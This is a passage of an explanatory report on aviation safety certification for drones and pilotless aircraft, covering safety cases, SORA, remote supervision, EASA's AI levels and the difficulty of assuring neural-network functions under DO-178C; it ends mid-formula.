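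A standard's argument can be good even if it is unstated, and a fixed list of objectives saves each manufacturer from inventing its own. Aviation software also has a good safety record. But Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether the standards "work". If nobody knows which objectives produce the safety record, it is hard to tell which ones a new technology can safely replace.

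The *Overarching Properties* are an attempt to state what any replacement must achieve. A working group that grew out of FAA workshops developed them, and NASA published them in 2019. There are three:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete, including everything that regulations and the safety assessment require.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
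- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Software that releases the parachute lacks intent if its description omits what to do when the main battery dies. It lacks correctness if it fires the parachute two seconds late, and innocuity if a leftover factory test command can open the parachute in flight.

The working group first tried to write fixed criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but case studies in 2018 revealed problems with this approach. An applicant therefore has to justify its objectives as well as show that it met them. Daw and Holloway call this a move "from box-ticking toward argued assurance" in *From Skepticism to Understanding*.

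Daw and Holloway cite a case study in which analysts examined a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The analysts established innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative enough. Daw and Holloway present this as evidence that the properties help find gaps. But the evidence would still be missing, and an authority would have to decide whether to approve the monitor. The properties also take the safety assessment as given, as DO-178C does, so checking them would not necessarily reveal a mistaken severity rating.

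### How doubts add up

Suppose an inspector is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims about the parachute. *Doubt* is the remaining 5 per cent, the probability that a claim is false. The top claim needs all five to be true, so the inspector's total doubt could be as high as

*0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.25, or 25 per cent.*

This limit holds whether or not the claims are independent. The total reaches 25 per cent if no two of the claims can be false together. If the claims are independent, the doubt is slightly lower:

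*1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23 per cent.*

The total is only 5 per cent if one mistake would make all five claims false and nothing else could make any of them false. For example, all the evidence might come from one test campaign, which was either sound or worthless.

Taking the lowest level gives the same answer as this most favourable case. Under SORA, a mitigation that meets every criterion at medium level has medium robustness, whether there are three criteria or thirty. The rule therefore does not account for the doubt that builds up as a case depends on more claims.

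If the parachute cuts the risk by 90 per cent when the top claim is true and does nothing when it is false, 5 per cent doubt about the claim leaves 14.5 per cent of the original risk, and 25 per cent doubt leaves 32.5 per cent. With the larger doubt, the parachute makes the flight about three times safer instead of nearly seven. These figures are pessimistic, because a parachute that falls short of a 90 per cent reduction would usually still reduce the risk somewhat. To keep the total doubt to 5 per cent without assuming independence, the inspector would need 99 per cent confidence in each claim.

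Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe two rules for combining confidence in separate claims. One multiplies the confidences, if the claims are independent. The other adds the doubts, which gives a safe but often very cautious limit. They suggest that combining 15 to 25 claims held with "high" confidence might give only "medium" confidence overall. If "high" means 95 per cent and the claims are independent, overall confidence is 46 per cent for 15 claims and 28 per cent for 25.

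More elaborate calculations have a poor record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety cases and found that all could give implausible results. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed a method that uses elementary probability and treats claims differently according to how much they depend on each other. Someone must still judge that dependence, which is difficult to measure.

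### Making the argument harder to satisfy

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's wider proposal for making safety cases more rigorous. They want each step to be *deductive*, meaning that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the one above. The parachute case therefore needs a further claim that the five claims in the table cover everything that matters. Someone then has to find evidence for that further claim, which makes the burning battery harder to overlook.

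They also want engineers to ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they recommend is

*(P(evidence if true) − P(evidence if false)) ÷ (P(evidence if true) + P(evidence if false)).*

A result near 1 means strong support, a result near 0 means almost none, and a negative result counts against the claim.

A parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of opening in all 30 tests, while one that opens 80 per cent of the time has a chance of about 0.1 per cent. A result of 30 successes therefore scores about 0.997 in favour of the more reliable parachute. But if the claim is that the parachute works in strong wind, and the team ran all 30 tests on calm days, the chance of 30 successes is the same whether the claim is true or false, so the score is zero.

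The evidence also has to be 30 successes in a row with no failures in other tests, because the wording "the parachute passed 30 tests" could describe a poor parachute that failed 20 others. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend putting numbers into the formula in most cases. They think rough judgements of low, medium and high are enough to expose weak evidence.

A reason to doubt the case is a *defeater*. An *undercutting* defeater weakens the link between evidence and claim, as the calm weather does. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's report that the parachute tangled in a rotor. The team must look for defeaters and record how it dealt with each one. It can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case, or consciously accept what remains as a *residual doubt*.

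A separate team can also build a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe. This team has the easier task, because one strong defeater is enough to undermine the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how strong evidence must be before an authority should accept a claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their method to safeguards against cyber misuse, notes that practitioners must set the threshold for each system. Two authorities could therefore agree on every doubt about the parachute but disagree on whether to accept the claim.

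### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. They may look for evidence that supports this and stop when they have enough.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, condemned the safety case as "lamentable".

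Haddon-Cave (2017) later said that the case had missed obvious risks while producing a large amount of paperwork declaring the aircraft safe. He called this "paper safety". The faults he found in the military's safety cases included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, he compared the work to archaeology because the team dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for gaps.

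Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and proportionate to the risk. He also wanted the organisation concerned to write its own. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent military airworthiness authority.

The Nimrod safety case is a strong counterexample to the idea that writing an argument forces people to think. But one accident cannot show whether safety cases generally do more harm than good, and an organisation that assumes its aircraft is safe could fill in a checklist as carelessly as it writes a safety case.

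Searching for defeaters is a direct response because it makes finding problems part of the job, but the method is not yet settled. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sorted actual defeaters into seven categories because engineers had no standard way to look for them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each doubt with its possible impact, the assumptions behind it and the reason for including or dismissing it, so that a reviewer could question the dismissal. The paper also warns that confidence figures can create an illusion of rigour. An applicant could reduce the parachute's total doubt from 25 per cent to 5 per cent by writing 1 per cent beside each claim, without running another test.

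Independent review is the other common remedy, but the Nimrod already had an independent adviser. According to Human Factors 101, the inquiry found that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "intelligent questions". Besides independence, a reviewer therefore needs enough knowledge and time to challenge the case. Bloomfield and Rushby add that outside reviewers tend to arrive late in development, when a serious objection is usually expensive to act on. Superficial review could also weaken SORA's high assurance level, where an authority's verification is useful only if its inspectors look beyond the paperwork.

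### After approval

Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases that nobody kept up to date. A SORA portfolio could also be left out of date, because its main purpose is to obtain an authorisation before flights begin.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Closing the Gap Between Approval and Assurance* (2026) compares SORA at SAIL III with the Foundation's own standard for drone operators, BARS-RPAS. Mining companies and humanitarian organisations use that standard to audit their contractors regularly. The working group found that the two share many aims but do not match requirement by requirement. For example, operators are expected to show under SORA that their crew is fit to fly, but SORA sets no limits on working hours. BARS-RPAS limits flight and duty times, and auditors check compliance.

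The group suggested that authorities could use the audit programme as a guide for overseeing operators after approval. Oversight after authorisation emerged as a key challenge in its survey of national aviation authorities, but the survey drew only 18 responses, and the Foundation acknowledges that it needs a larger one to get representative results. The Foundation also has an interest in the conclusion because it runs the audit programme.

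SORA also sets requirements for what happens after approval. From SAIL III, the operator must have a way to check continuously that it is following its authorisation and that its mitigations are still appropriate. It must also analyse incidents and report design-related ones to the drone's designer. But this is mostly the operator checking itself. An outside auditor could check the packing log to see whether anyone had repacked the parachute on schedule, which no document written before the first flight can show.

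## What changes when no pilot can intervene

*Autonomy* concerns who can act during the flight, which is separate from whether the aircraft's behaviour comes from *learning*. An aircraft can fly without a pilot or any artificial intelligence. Autopilots have followed written rules for decades, and a manufacturer can extend the same kind of software to taxiing, take-off and landing, with every response specified in advance. A learned function can also advise two pilots in an airliner's cockpit. Removing the pilot makes certification harder even if nothing on board uses machine learning.

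The EU's drone regulation defines an *autonomous operation* as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. In other automated flights, the remote pilot may let the drone fly itself but must monitor its course and remain able to change it at any time. SORA allows autonomous operations, though an operator would struggle to claim some of SORA's credits. The credit for watching the ground, for example, depends on somebody being able to steer the drone away from people.

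### Where the rules rely on a pilot

Three of the five severity classes for airliner failures refer to the crew's workload. For example, a failure can be major because it significantly increases the pilots' workload. Without pilots, engineers have to classify the failure by what happens to the flight when no person does that work. If software does it reliably, the failure may be only minor. If nothing does it and the aircraft crashes, the failure is catastrophic, and the design assurance level (DAL) of the function rises from C to A. Guidance that JARUS published in 2015 for remotely piloted aircraft keeps workload in the definitions but applies it to the remote crew, so it helps only while there is a remote crew.

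**Recovery.** An airliner's safety assessment may assume that pilots respond correctly to a clear warning. A system that replaces the pilots in this role has to detect the problem, choose a response and carry it out, and the manufacturer must account for failures in all three. The system's development assurance level (DAL) depends on what happens if it does nothing or does the wrong thing.

This makes the machine look worse by comparison than it really is, because the old assessment treated the pilot as perfect. The 737 MAX accidents showed how wrong that assumption can be. But pilots also deal with problems that no fault tree contains, and removing the pilot removes those recoveries along with the errors. In June 2025 EASA finished a study of flying airliners with fewer pilots. According to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the international pilots'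 federation took the result as proof that its safety concerns were real. The federation has an obvious interest in keeping pilots, but the study concerned removing one of two pilots, a much smaller step than removing both.

**See-and-avoid.** American flight rules require whoever operates an aircraft to watch for others and keep clear of them. With no pilot on board, a detect-and-avoid system has to do the watching. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company that is automating a cargo aeroplane, bases its system on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance algorithm developed by the FAA. The system alerts a remote pilot and suggests manoeuvres. If nobody could intervene, it would also have to fly the manoeuvres. A pilot can reject bad advice, but a wrong automatic turn could cause the collision it was meant to prevent, so the software might need a higher DAL.

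In the United States, the pilot in command decides whether an aircraft is in a condition for safe flight and must end the flight if the aircraft becomes unairworthy. Without a pilot, a mechanic can still check the aircraft's condition before takeoff. In the air, sensors have to detect the smoke or unusual vibration that a pilot might have noticed, and the software needs a rule for when to continue, divert or land at once. A vibration sensor that supplements the pilot on a crewed aircraft may be the only way to detect a cracked propeller blade on an uncrewed one. If that sensor can fail without anyone noticing, the limits on hidden failures also apply to it.

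### Losing a navigation source

Suppose a small cargo aeroplane is flying in cloud and its satellite navigation receiver stops working. The receiver fails once in 100,000 flight hours. (The aeroplane and the failure rates are invented.)

If a pilot is on board, they respond to the warning by tuning in a radio beacon or asking an air traffic controller for headings. This adds significantly to their work, so the failure is classed as major. The receiver just meets the limit of one failure in 100,000 hours and level C is enough, so no further analysis is needed.

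With no pilot and no backup, the aeroplane cannot find an airport and eventually crashes. The failure is now catastrophic and happens 10,000 times too often. A better receiver would not solve the problem, because no single failure may be catastrophic. The manufacturer has to add a second source of position, and the chance that it fails to take over can be no more than

*1/1,000,000,000 ÷ 1/100,000 = 1 in 10,000.*

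That allowance has to cover failures of both the backup and the software that detects the loss and switches sources. Even with a perfect backup, if the software missed one loss in 1,000, the aeroplane would crash from this cause once in 100 million hours, ten times the limit.

The navigation function also rises to level A. Developing the two sources independently could lower the level required for one or both, but the switching software needs level A if an error in it could disable both sources.

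A second satellite receiver would be a poor backup, because jamming could block both. An inertial unit, which works out position from the aeroplane's own movements, needs no outside signal, but its error grows with time. If it drifts by one nautical mile an hour, the position could be wrong by about 460 metres after 15 minutes. That may be accurate enough to avoid a mountain but not to find a runway 30 metres wide, so the aeroplane needs another aid for landing, such as a camera or a transmitter on the ground.

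A wrong position can be more dangerous than a missing one. A pilot may see that the runway is not where the display shows it. Software that compares two sources can detect that they disagree but can't identify which one is wrong. With three, it can reject the one that disagrees with the other two, unless two are wrong in the same way.

A remote pilot could help, but only over the data link. If the link is unavailable for one-thousandth of the time and fails independently of the receiver, the aeroplane again loses both its navigation and its remote pilot once in 100 million hours. Interference that affected both the link and the receiver would make this happen more often. The aeroplane therefore needs a way to recover by itself from any failure that would otherwise be catastrophic.

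### The EHang EH216-S

The EH216-S is an electric aircraft with two passenger seats and no pilot on board. Its maker, the Chinese company EHang, applied for a type certificate in December 2020. China's civil aviation authority, the CAAC, had no suitable airworthiness code, so it wrote one for this aircraft and issued it on 9 February 2022. China presented the text in ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022). The CAAC awarded the certificate on 13 October 2023, according to The Economist's *China approves the world’s first flying taxi*.

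The approval covers the aircraft, the ground control station and the data links. Its rule on failures closely follows the one for airliners. Other requirements limit how much the design may rely on the remote crew:

- The flight control system must not depend on the data link, and the aircraft must be able to fly on if the link drops.
- If the link uses commercial mobile networks, the backup must use a different provider.
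- A propulsion failure must not require immediate action from the remote crew to keep the remaining motors working.
- Operating the ground station must not take exceptional skill or alertness, and its workload assessment must consider what happens if a crew member is incapacitated.

The remote crew can still take direct control, but the system must keep their commands within the aircraft's limits. So the EH216-S is pilotless only in that the pilot is not on board. The CAAC requires a person who can intervene, but does not let the design depend on that person acting quickly.

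The special conditions have no section on learned functions. They require the aircraft to follow a flight plan, and EHang (2026) described demonstration flights in Hong Kong as following pre-programmed routes. Both suggest that written rules determine where the aircraft flies, but it could still have a learned component.

EHang's *Airworthiness Certification Process* dates the production certificate to March 2024 and the first operators' certificates to March 2025. Sources conflict on whether commercial operation followed. EHang's *EH216-S Completes Central Asia’s First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (August 2026) described the aircraft as in commercial operation. A month later, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) still treated commercial flights as a future step, and Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* reported an "indefinite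 regulatory stall at home".

By then, EHang had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, all of them safe according to 闫. If 5,000 flights ended without an accident, the 95 per cent upper limit on the accident rate is about one in 1,700 flights. That experience is useful, but it is far too limited to confirm that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, so that claim still depends on the design analysis.

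### Reliable Robotics and Wisk

In the United States, Reliable Robotics is modifying the Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine aeroplane widely used for cargo. Lee (2023) reported that the FAA accepted the company's certification plan in July 2023. That November, according to Aviation Week, a Caravan with nobody on board taxied, took off, flew a pattern and landed in about 12 minutes. A remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away.

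Reliable Robotics' first product will keep a pilot on board. According to Automated Warehouse's *Reliable Robotics achieves major FAA milestone*, the certification basis covers an autopilot that stays on from taxiing to landing, with one pilot to handle unexpected procedures. The FAA would approve it through a supplemental type certificate, which covers a change to an existing design. The company is also pursuing a second approval in parallel, for the ground station, the data link and the procedures for losing that link, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Prepares For Guam Deployment, TIA Campaign*.

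By April 2026, the FAA had agreed to how Reliable Robotics would show compliance, and the company was delivering the evidence. In October, its chief executive expected approval of the first product within 18 to 24 months. Moving the pilot to the ground could take at least three years, according to UA.News' *Reliable Robotics raises $115 million, surpasses $1 billion valuation*. The company's accounts of the project describe automation and remote piloting, but they don't include a learned function among the items for approval.

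Demonstrations can make such projects look further along than they are. AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* reported that Reliable flew a Caravan at Albuquerque's airport in October 2026 under a remote pilot's supervision, but that the FAA did not say whether a safety pilot was also on board.

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is trying to certify a passenger aircraft with no cockpit controls. ASDNews' *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2025) reports that the four-seat Generation 6 electric air taxi first flew in December 2025 and that Wisk has applied for a type certificate. New Atlas reports that a "Multi-Vehicle Supervisor" on the ground replaces the pilot. When Wisk unveiled the design in 2022, it described the decision-making software as deterministic and based on procedures, which means the software follows written rules rather than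 learned behaviour.

The FAA has not certified the aircraft. In March 2026, Wisk said that trials in Texas would help fill regulatory gaps on airworthiness, ground risk and pilot certification, and define the remote supervisor's role. A second aircraft has since joined the flight tests, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wisk expands autonomous eVTOL testing with second Generation 6 aircraft*.

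On 29 October, Wisk opened a landing pad for testing autonomous aircraft at Hollister, California, where it plans to practise landings without GPS. AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026) reports that tests there could continue into early 2028. The FAA's draft standards for such pads will not cover aircraft without an on-board pilot until after further research.

### EASA's levels of AI

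EASA grades AI systems by how much authority a person keeps. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes level 0, and its 2024 concept paper defines the divisions of the higher levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct interaction with it |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Keeps full authority |
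| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Keeps full authority |
| 2A | Decides or acts under a person's direction | Can check every decision and override every action |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks with a person | Can intervene in every action, but shares authority |
| 3A | Decides and acts itself | Can override it when an alert shows that safety requires this |
| 3B | Decides and acts itself | Nothing, because no person is involved |

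EASA splits level 3 by whether a human remains in the operation. Its example of level 3A is an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

In the 2024 version, the levels apply only to systems that contain machine learning, so they cannot serve as a general measure of autonomy. A pilotless aircraft running entirely on written rules would have no AI level, while a camera that uses a neural network to help an airline pilot find the runway could be level 1.

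The 2024 paper gave detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed new version, the first to explore level 3. EASA (2026) said the human might be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposal, describes two substitutes for constant supervision: a remote person who steps in when alerted, and an independent system that watches in a person's place.

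Neither is law yet. EASA's first proposed AI rules, from November 2025, cover only systems that assist or cooperate with people. In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal.

### Does a remote supervisor count as a mitigation?

A supervisor on the ground who hears that a runway has closed, or sees smoke on a camera, can act even if the designers wrote no rule for the situation. The supervisor also does not share the aircraft's faults, and can ground a whole fleet after one strange event. Distance alone need not prevent this kind of supervision. In September 2026 Joby, an air taxi company, flew an automated Caravan across the United States under remote supervision from up to 2,323 miles away, according to AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*. The safety pilot on board made no control inputs. But because the flight needed no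 rescue, it is weak evidence of how well the supervisor would have performed one.

The first difficulty is that a remote supervisor may respond too late. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Those drivers were already in the vehicle, whereas a remote supervisor may first have to work out which aircraft is in trouble, and the command then has to cross the data link. The supervisor may respond quickly enough to choose another airport, but not to recover an aircraft that has just lost a motor at 30 metres.

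People are also poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half-hour. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. People whose system had shown constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system had varied in reliability caught about four in five. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all of the failures. Good automation can therefore make people worse at supervising it, but the design of their job matters too.

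Level 3A relies on alerts to reduce the supervisor's need for constant attention, but alerts work only if the aircraft detects that something is wrong. If its position estimate is false and its monitor does not flag the error, the supervisor gets no alert, so the same fault defeats both the monitor and the supervisor.

Sharing a supervisor adds another dependence. Suppose one person oversees ten aircraft, each needing five minutes of help once in 100 hours. The other nine would keep the supervisor busy for

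*9 × 1/100 × 5/60 = 0.0075, or 0.75 per cent of the time.*

Only about one call in 130 would have to wait. But if jamming affects all ten aircraft at once, the last one waits 45 minutes, and a small electric aircraft may not have enough charge left.

A supervisor can also cause an accident. In April 2006 a US border patrol Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, injuring no one. The pilot's console had locked up, and the pilot moved to a second one, where a lever was in the position that cut off the fuel. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist for switching consoles, and also criticised the border patrol's oversight.

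These objections are reasons to test a supervisor like any other mitigation instead of assuming success, as the FAA allows for a pilot on board. Suppose the alert works 99 per cent of the time, the link is available 99 per cent of the time, the supervisor understands the problem in time in 90 per cent of cases, and the response is right in 95 per cent of those. The chance of a rescue is

*0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.84.*

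That is a worthwhile reduction in risk, but less than the 90 per cent expected of a medium-robustness parachute under SORA. To reach 99 per cent, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 99.75 per cent of the time. A manufacturer could measure the two human steps in a simulator by testing ordinary supervisors without warning, late in a shift, with several aircraft in trouble at once. The credit should then apply only to failures that leave supervisors at least as much time as they needed in the test.

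## Why learned behaviour does not fit the usual evidence

The developer of a learned function has to show that it works, whether the function advises a pilot or replaces one. For conventional airborne software, most of that evidence comes from following DO-178C, which assumes that people decided what the program should do and then wrote it.

A *neural network*, the most common kind of learned function, does simple arithmetic in many stages. It multiplies its inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next stage. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the outputs match the right answers for a set of examples. The networks in this section stop learning before flight, so the same image always produces the same output.

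SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE set out the resulting problems in a joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988 or ER-022. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) summarises its main points. Existing standards do not account for designs derived from data, and gaps in the data can cause unintended behaviour that ordinary testing may miss. People may be unable to explain a network's output, and the conventional systems around the network have to accommodate a component whose performance is statistical.

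### What happens to the DO-178C evidence

A requirement for conventional software can be exact, such as "raise the spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are at idle". For a network that detects airport signs, an engineer can write "detect every No Entry sign within 85 metres", but nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a No Entry sign in rain at dusk. The training images have to fill that gap, but they fix the right answer only for the images in the set. The training process determines how the network responds to every other image. If the set leaves out a kind of image the network needs, a requirement is missing, and a reviewer will find that much harder to notice than a gap in a written specification.

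The problem is smaller when a network imitates something engineers have already fully specified. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks to reproduce the tables behind two simplified collision-avoidance systems, because full-size tables need more memory than current aircraft computers have. They compared network and table at every entry. The best networks matched at least 97 per cent of the entries, and a small extra table supplied the right answers for the rest. The combined system is correct at every point in the table, but real encounters usually fall between points, so the system also needs a justified way of rounding. The same check cannot be done for networks that interpret camera images, because no such table exists for them.

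DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Tracing exposes requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. In a neural network, no particular weight handles rain, and many weights contribute to every output. In a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the committee behind the statement of concerns described a machine-learned design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

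Developers can trace the data instead, for example by linking a requirement about rain to the rainy images. This shows whether the data cover the requirement, but not what the network learned from them. If every rainy image came from Boston, the network might have learned about Boston's signs rather than rain.

**Structural coverage.** At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. In the spoiler program, a statement that never ran would reveal a situation that nobody had tested. A network's code mostly repeats the same multiplication and addition, and all of it runs whatever the image shows. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage. Training could leave a weight at −0.3 when 0.3 would have been right, and coverage would still be 100 per cent. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems (2021)* warned that existing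 standards might miss the intent of certification even where developers could apply them.

**Abnormal inputs.** Developers of conventional software also test values that should never occur, such as a negative airspeed, and check that the program handles them safely. Camera images have no obvious limits that separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. In a picture of a sign half covered by snow, every pixel has a valid brightness and only the combination is unusual. There are also too many possible images to test them all. Even a grey image of 10 pixels by 10, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10<sup>241</sup> possibilities. Developers can test selected disturbances such as blur, noise and glare, but a network that handles each one separately may still fail when two occur together.

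### Two meanings of robustness

Tests with disturbed images measure *model robustness*, the stability of a network's output. SORA's *mitigation robustness* is a separate property that depends on integrity and assurance. A device can be high in one and low in the other.

Suppose the manufacturer of the roof-inspection drone replaces the parachute's tilt sensor with a neural network that uses motion-sensor data to detect whether the drone is falling. A network that always output "not falling" would have perfect model robustness, because no disturbance could change its output. But the parachute would never open, so the mitigation would have no integrity.

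A better network might detect every fall in trials and produce the same output in 99.9 per cent of tests with added sensor noise. But if the operator's only proof were a declaration, mitigation robustness would still be low and the parachute would receive no credit.

A mitigation can also have high robustness even if its network has poor model robustness. Suppose the manufacturer keeps the tilt sensor and adds a network that can sometimes open the parachute sooner. Slight vibration is enough to change the network's output, so its model robustness is poor. But a simple circuit blocks the network's signal unless the rotors have already stopped, so the network cannot open the parachute in normal flight. The mitigation can have high robustness if the device cuts the risk by 99 per cent with the tilt sensor alone and the authorities have verified the design, procedures and training.

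Model robustness matters most when the mitigation depends on the network. In that case, the disturbance tests are part of the evidence that the device has the integrity its operator claims.

### From wrong frames to dangerous failures

Developers usually report a network's accuracy as the share of test images it gets right, whereas a safety assessment needs a number of failures per hour or per flight. A detector that is wrong on 1 per cent of frames, at 10 frames a second, makes

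*0.01 × 10 × 3,600 = 360 errors an hour.*

The limit for a major failure condition is about one per 100,000 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a wrong frame is not yet a failure condition.

Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second and is 99 per cent accurate, so it gets 360 of its 36,000 frames wrong each hour. Suppose also that the aircraft loses track of an obstacle only after three wrong frames in a row. If the errors are independent, this happens about 36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036 times an hour, or once in 28 hours. If all 360 errors occur together, when the aircraft turns towards a low sun, accuracy is still 99 per cent, but the detector is blind for 36 seconds in every hour. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time.

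The consequences also depend on what the rest of the system does. If a single false detection applies the brakes, 360 errors could cause hundreds of unnecessary stops, whereas a false detection that only puts a symbol on the pilot's display makes the symbol flicker for a tenth of a second. The time at risk also matters. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems (2023)* gives the limit for a level C runway detector as one failure in 10,000 approaches, counted per approach because the detector does nothing during the rest of the flight.

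Since a fixed network always makes the same mistake on the same image, its failure rate depends on how often the aircraft meets the images it gets wrong:

*failure probability = the combined probability of all inputs that the network gets wrong.*

The same network can therefore have different failure rates at different airports. If it is wrong on 1 per cent of images in clear air and 20 per cent in fog, its overall error rate is about 1.4 per cent at an airport that has fog 2 per cent of the time and 4.8 per cent at one that has fog 20 per cent of the time.

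Developers of conventional software fix the errors they know about, whereas developers of a neural network expect some to remain, often frequently enough to measure. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) therefore expects authorities to require both a design assurance level and a numerical failure limit for learned components.

### Working back from a safety target

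Pai, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposes a way to derive the accuracy a network needs from such a limit. The example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign, adapted from an earlier study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). A network examines each camera image, and a simple rule combines the results. The method runs as follows:

1. **Rate the failure.** The pilots are still looking for signs themselves, so a missing warning is a minor failure condition. The limit is one in 1,000 flight hours.
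2. **Divide up the limit.** The fault tree allows missed signs to cause four failures in 10,000 flights. Assuming a four-hour flight with two signs on average, Pai halves this to two in 10,000, or one in 5,000 taxi operations.
3. **Count the images available.** The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots and the system looks for signs up to 85 metres away. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react uses 46 metres, and braking takes another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the system examines 12 images.
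4. **Choose a voting rule.** The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.
5. **Find the tolerable miss rate.** Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign altogether is the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of

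   *C*(12, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *i*</sup>,

   where *C*(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This sum reaches the limit when *p* is about 12.4 per cent. Pai requires 10 per cent, which would reduce missed signs to about one in 20,000.
6. **Set the size of the test.** To check the 10 per cent figure with a suitable margin, the developer needs 26,393 independent images.

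A network that is wrong on one image in ten can meet a limit of one failure in 5,000, because the voting rule removes most of the errors. The result depends on both the miss rate and the voting rule. The earlier study allowed a miss rate of 19 per cent and required 5 detections out of 12, which by Pai's formula would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

The assumption of independence is the weak point, because the camera takes all 12 pictures of the same sign within 1.2 seconds and in the same light. Dirt on the lens that hides the sign in one picture will probably hide it in all of them. If the 12 answers always agreed, voting would not help, and the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

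Even slight clustering of misses can push the system over the limit. Suppose glare completely hides one sign in 1,000, and the network misses 9.9 per cent of images of the other signs, each independently. Its average miss rate is just under 10 per cent, so it passes the test on single images. But the system misses at least one sign in 1,000, which is at least five times the limit.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but says the formula is only for setting requirements. The developer must verify that the system meets them using realistic image sequences, including the requirement that the system as a whole misses no more than one sign in 5,000. This is a good answer, but it makes the 10 per cent figure a design target, so the evidence of safety has to come from the sequence test. That test would need about 15,000 separate approaches to signs without a miss under the zero-failure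 rule for software testing, and a fleet of airliners could record that many approaches.

The example also assumes a working camera and considers only missed signs. Pai acknowledges that ignoring false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. Pai leaves model robustness for later work, and suggests that this work divide the 12.4 per cent between errors caused by disturbed or unusual images and errors on ordinary new ones.

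### What a generalisation bound promises

*Generalisation* is a network's ability to give right answers for inputs that were not in its training data. Its true error rate in service is impossible to measure in advance, but a *generalisation bound* limits how far that rate is likely to be from the measured one. Pai uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. For *n* independent test images, the probability that the two rates differ by more than *ε* is at most

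2*e*<sup>−2*nε*²</sup>.

The required miss rate is 10 per cent and the highest tolerable one is 12.4 per cent. Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as *ε* and accepts a probability of one in 1,000 that the bound fails. Then

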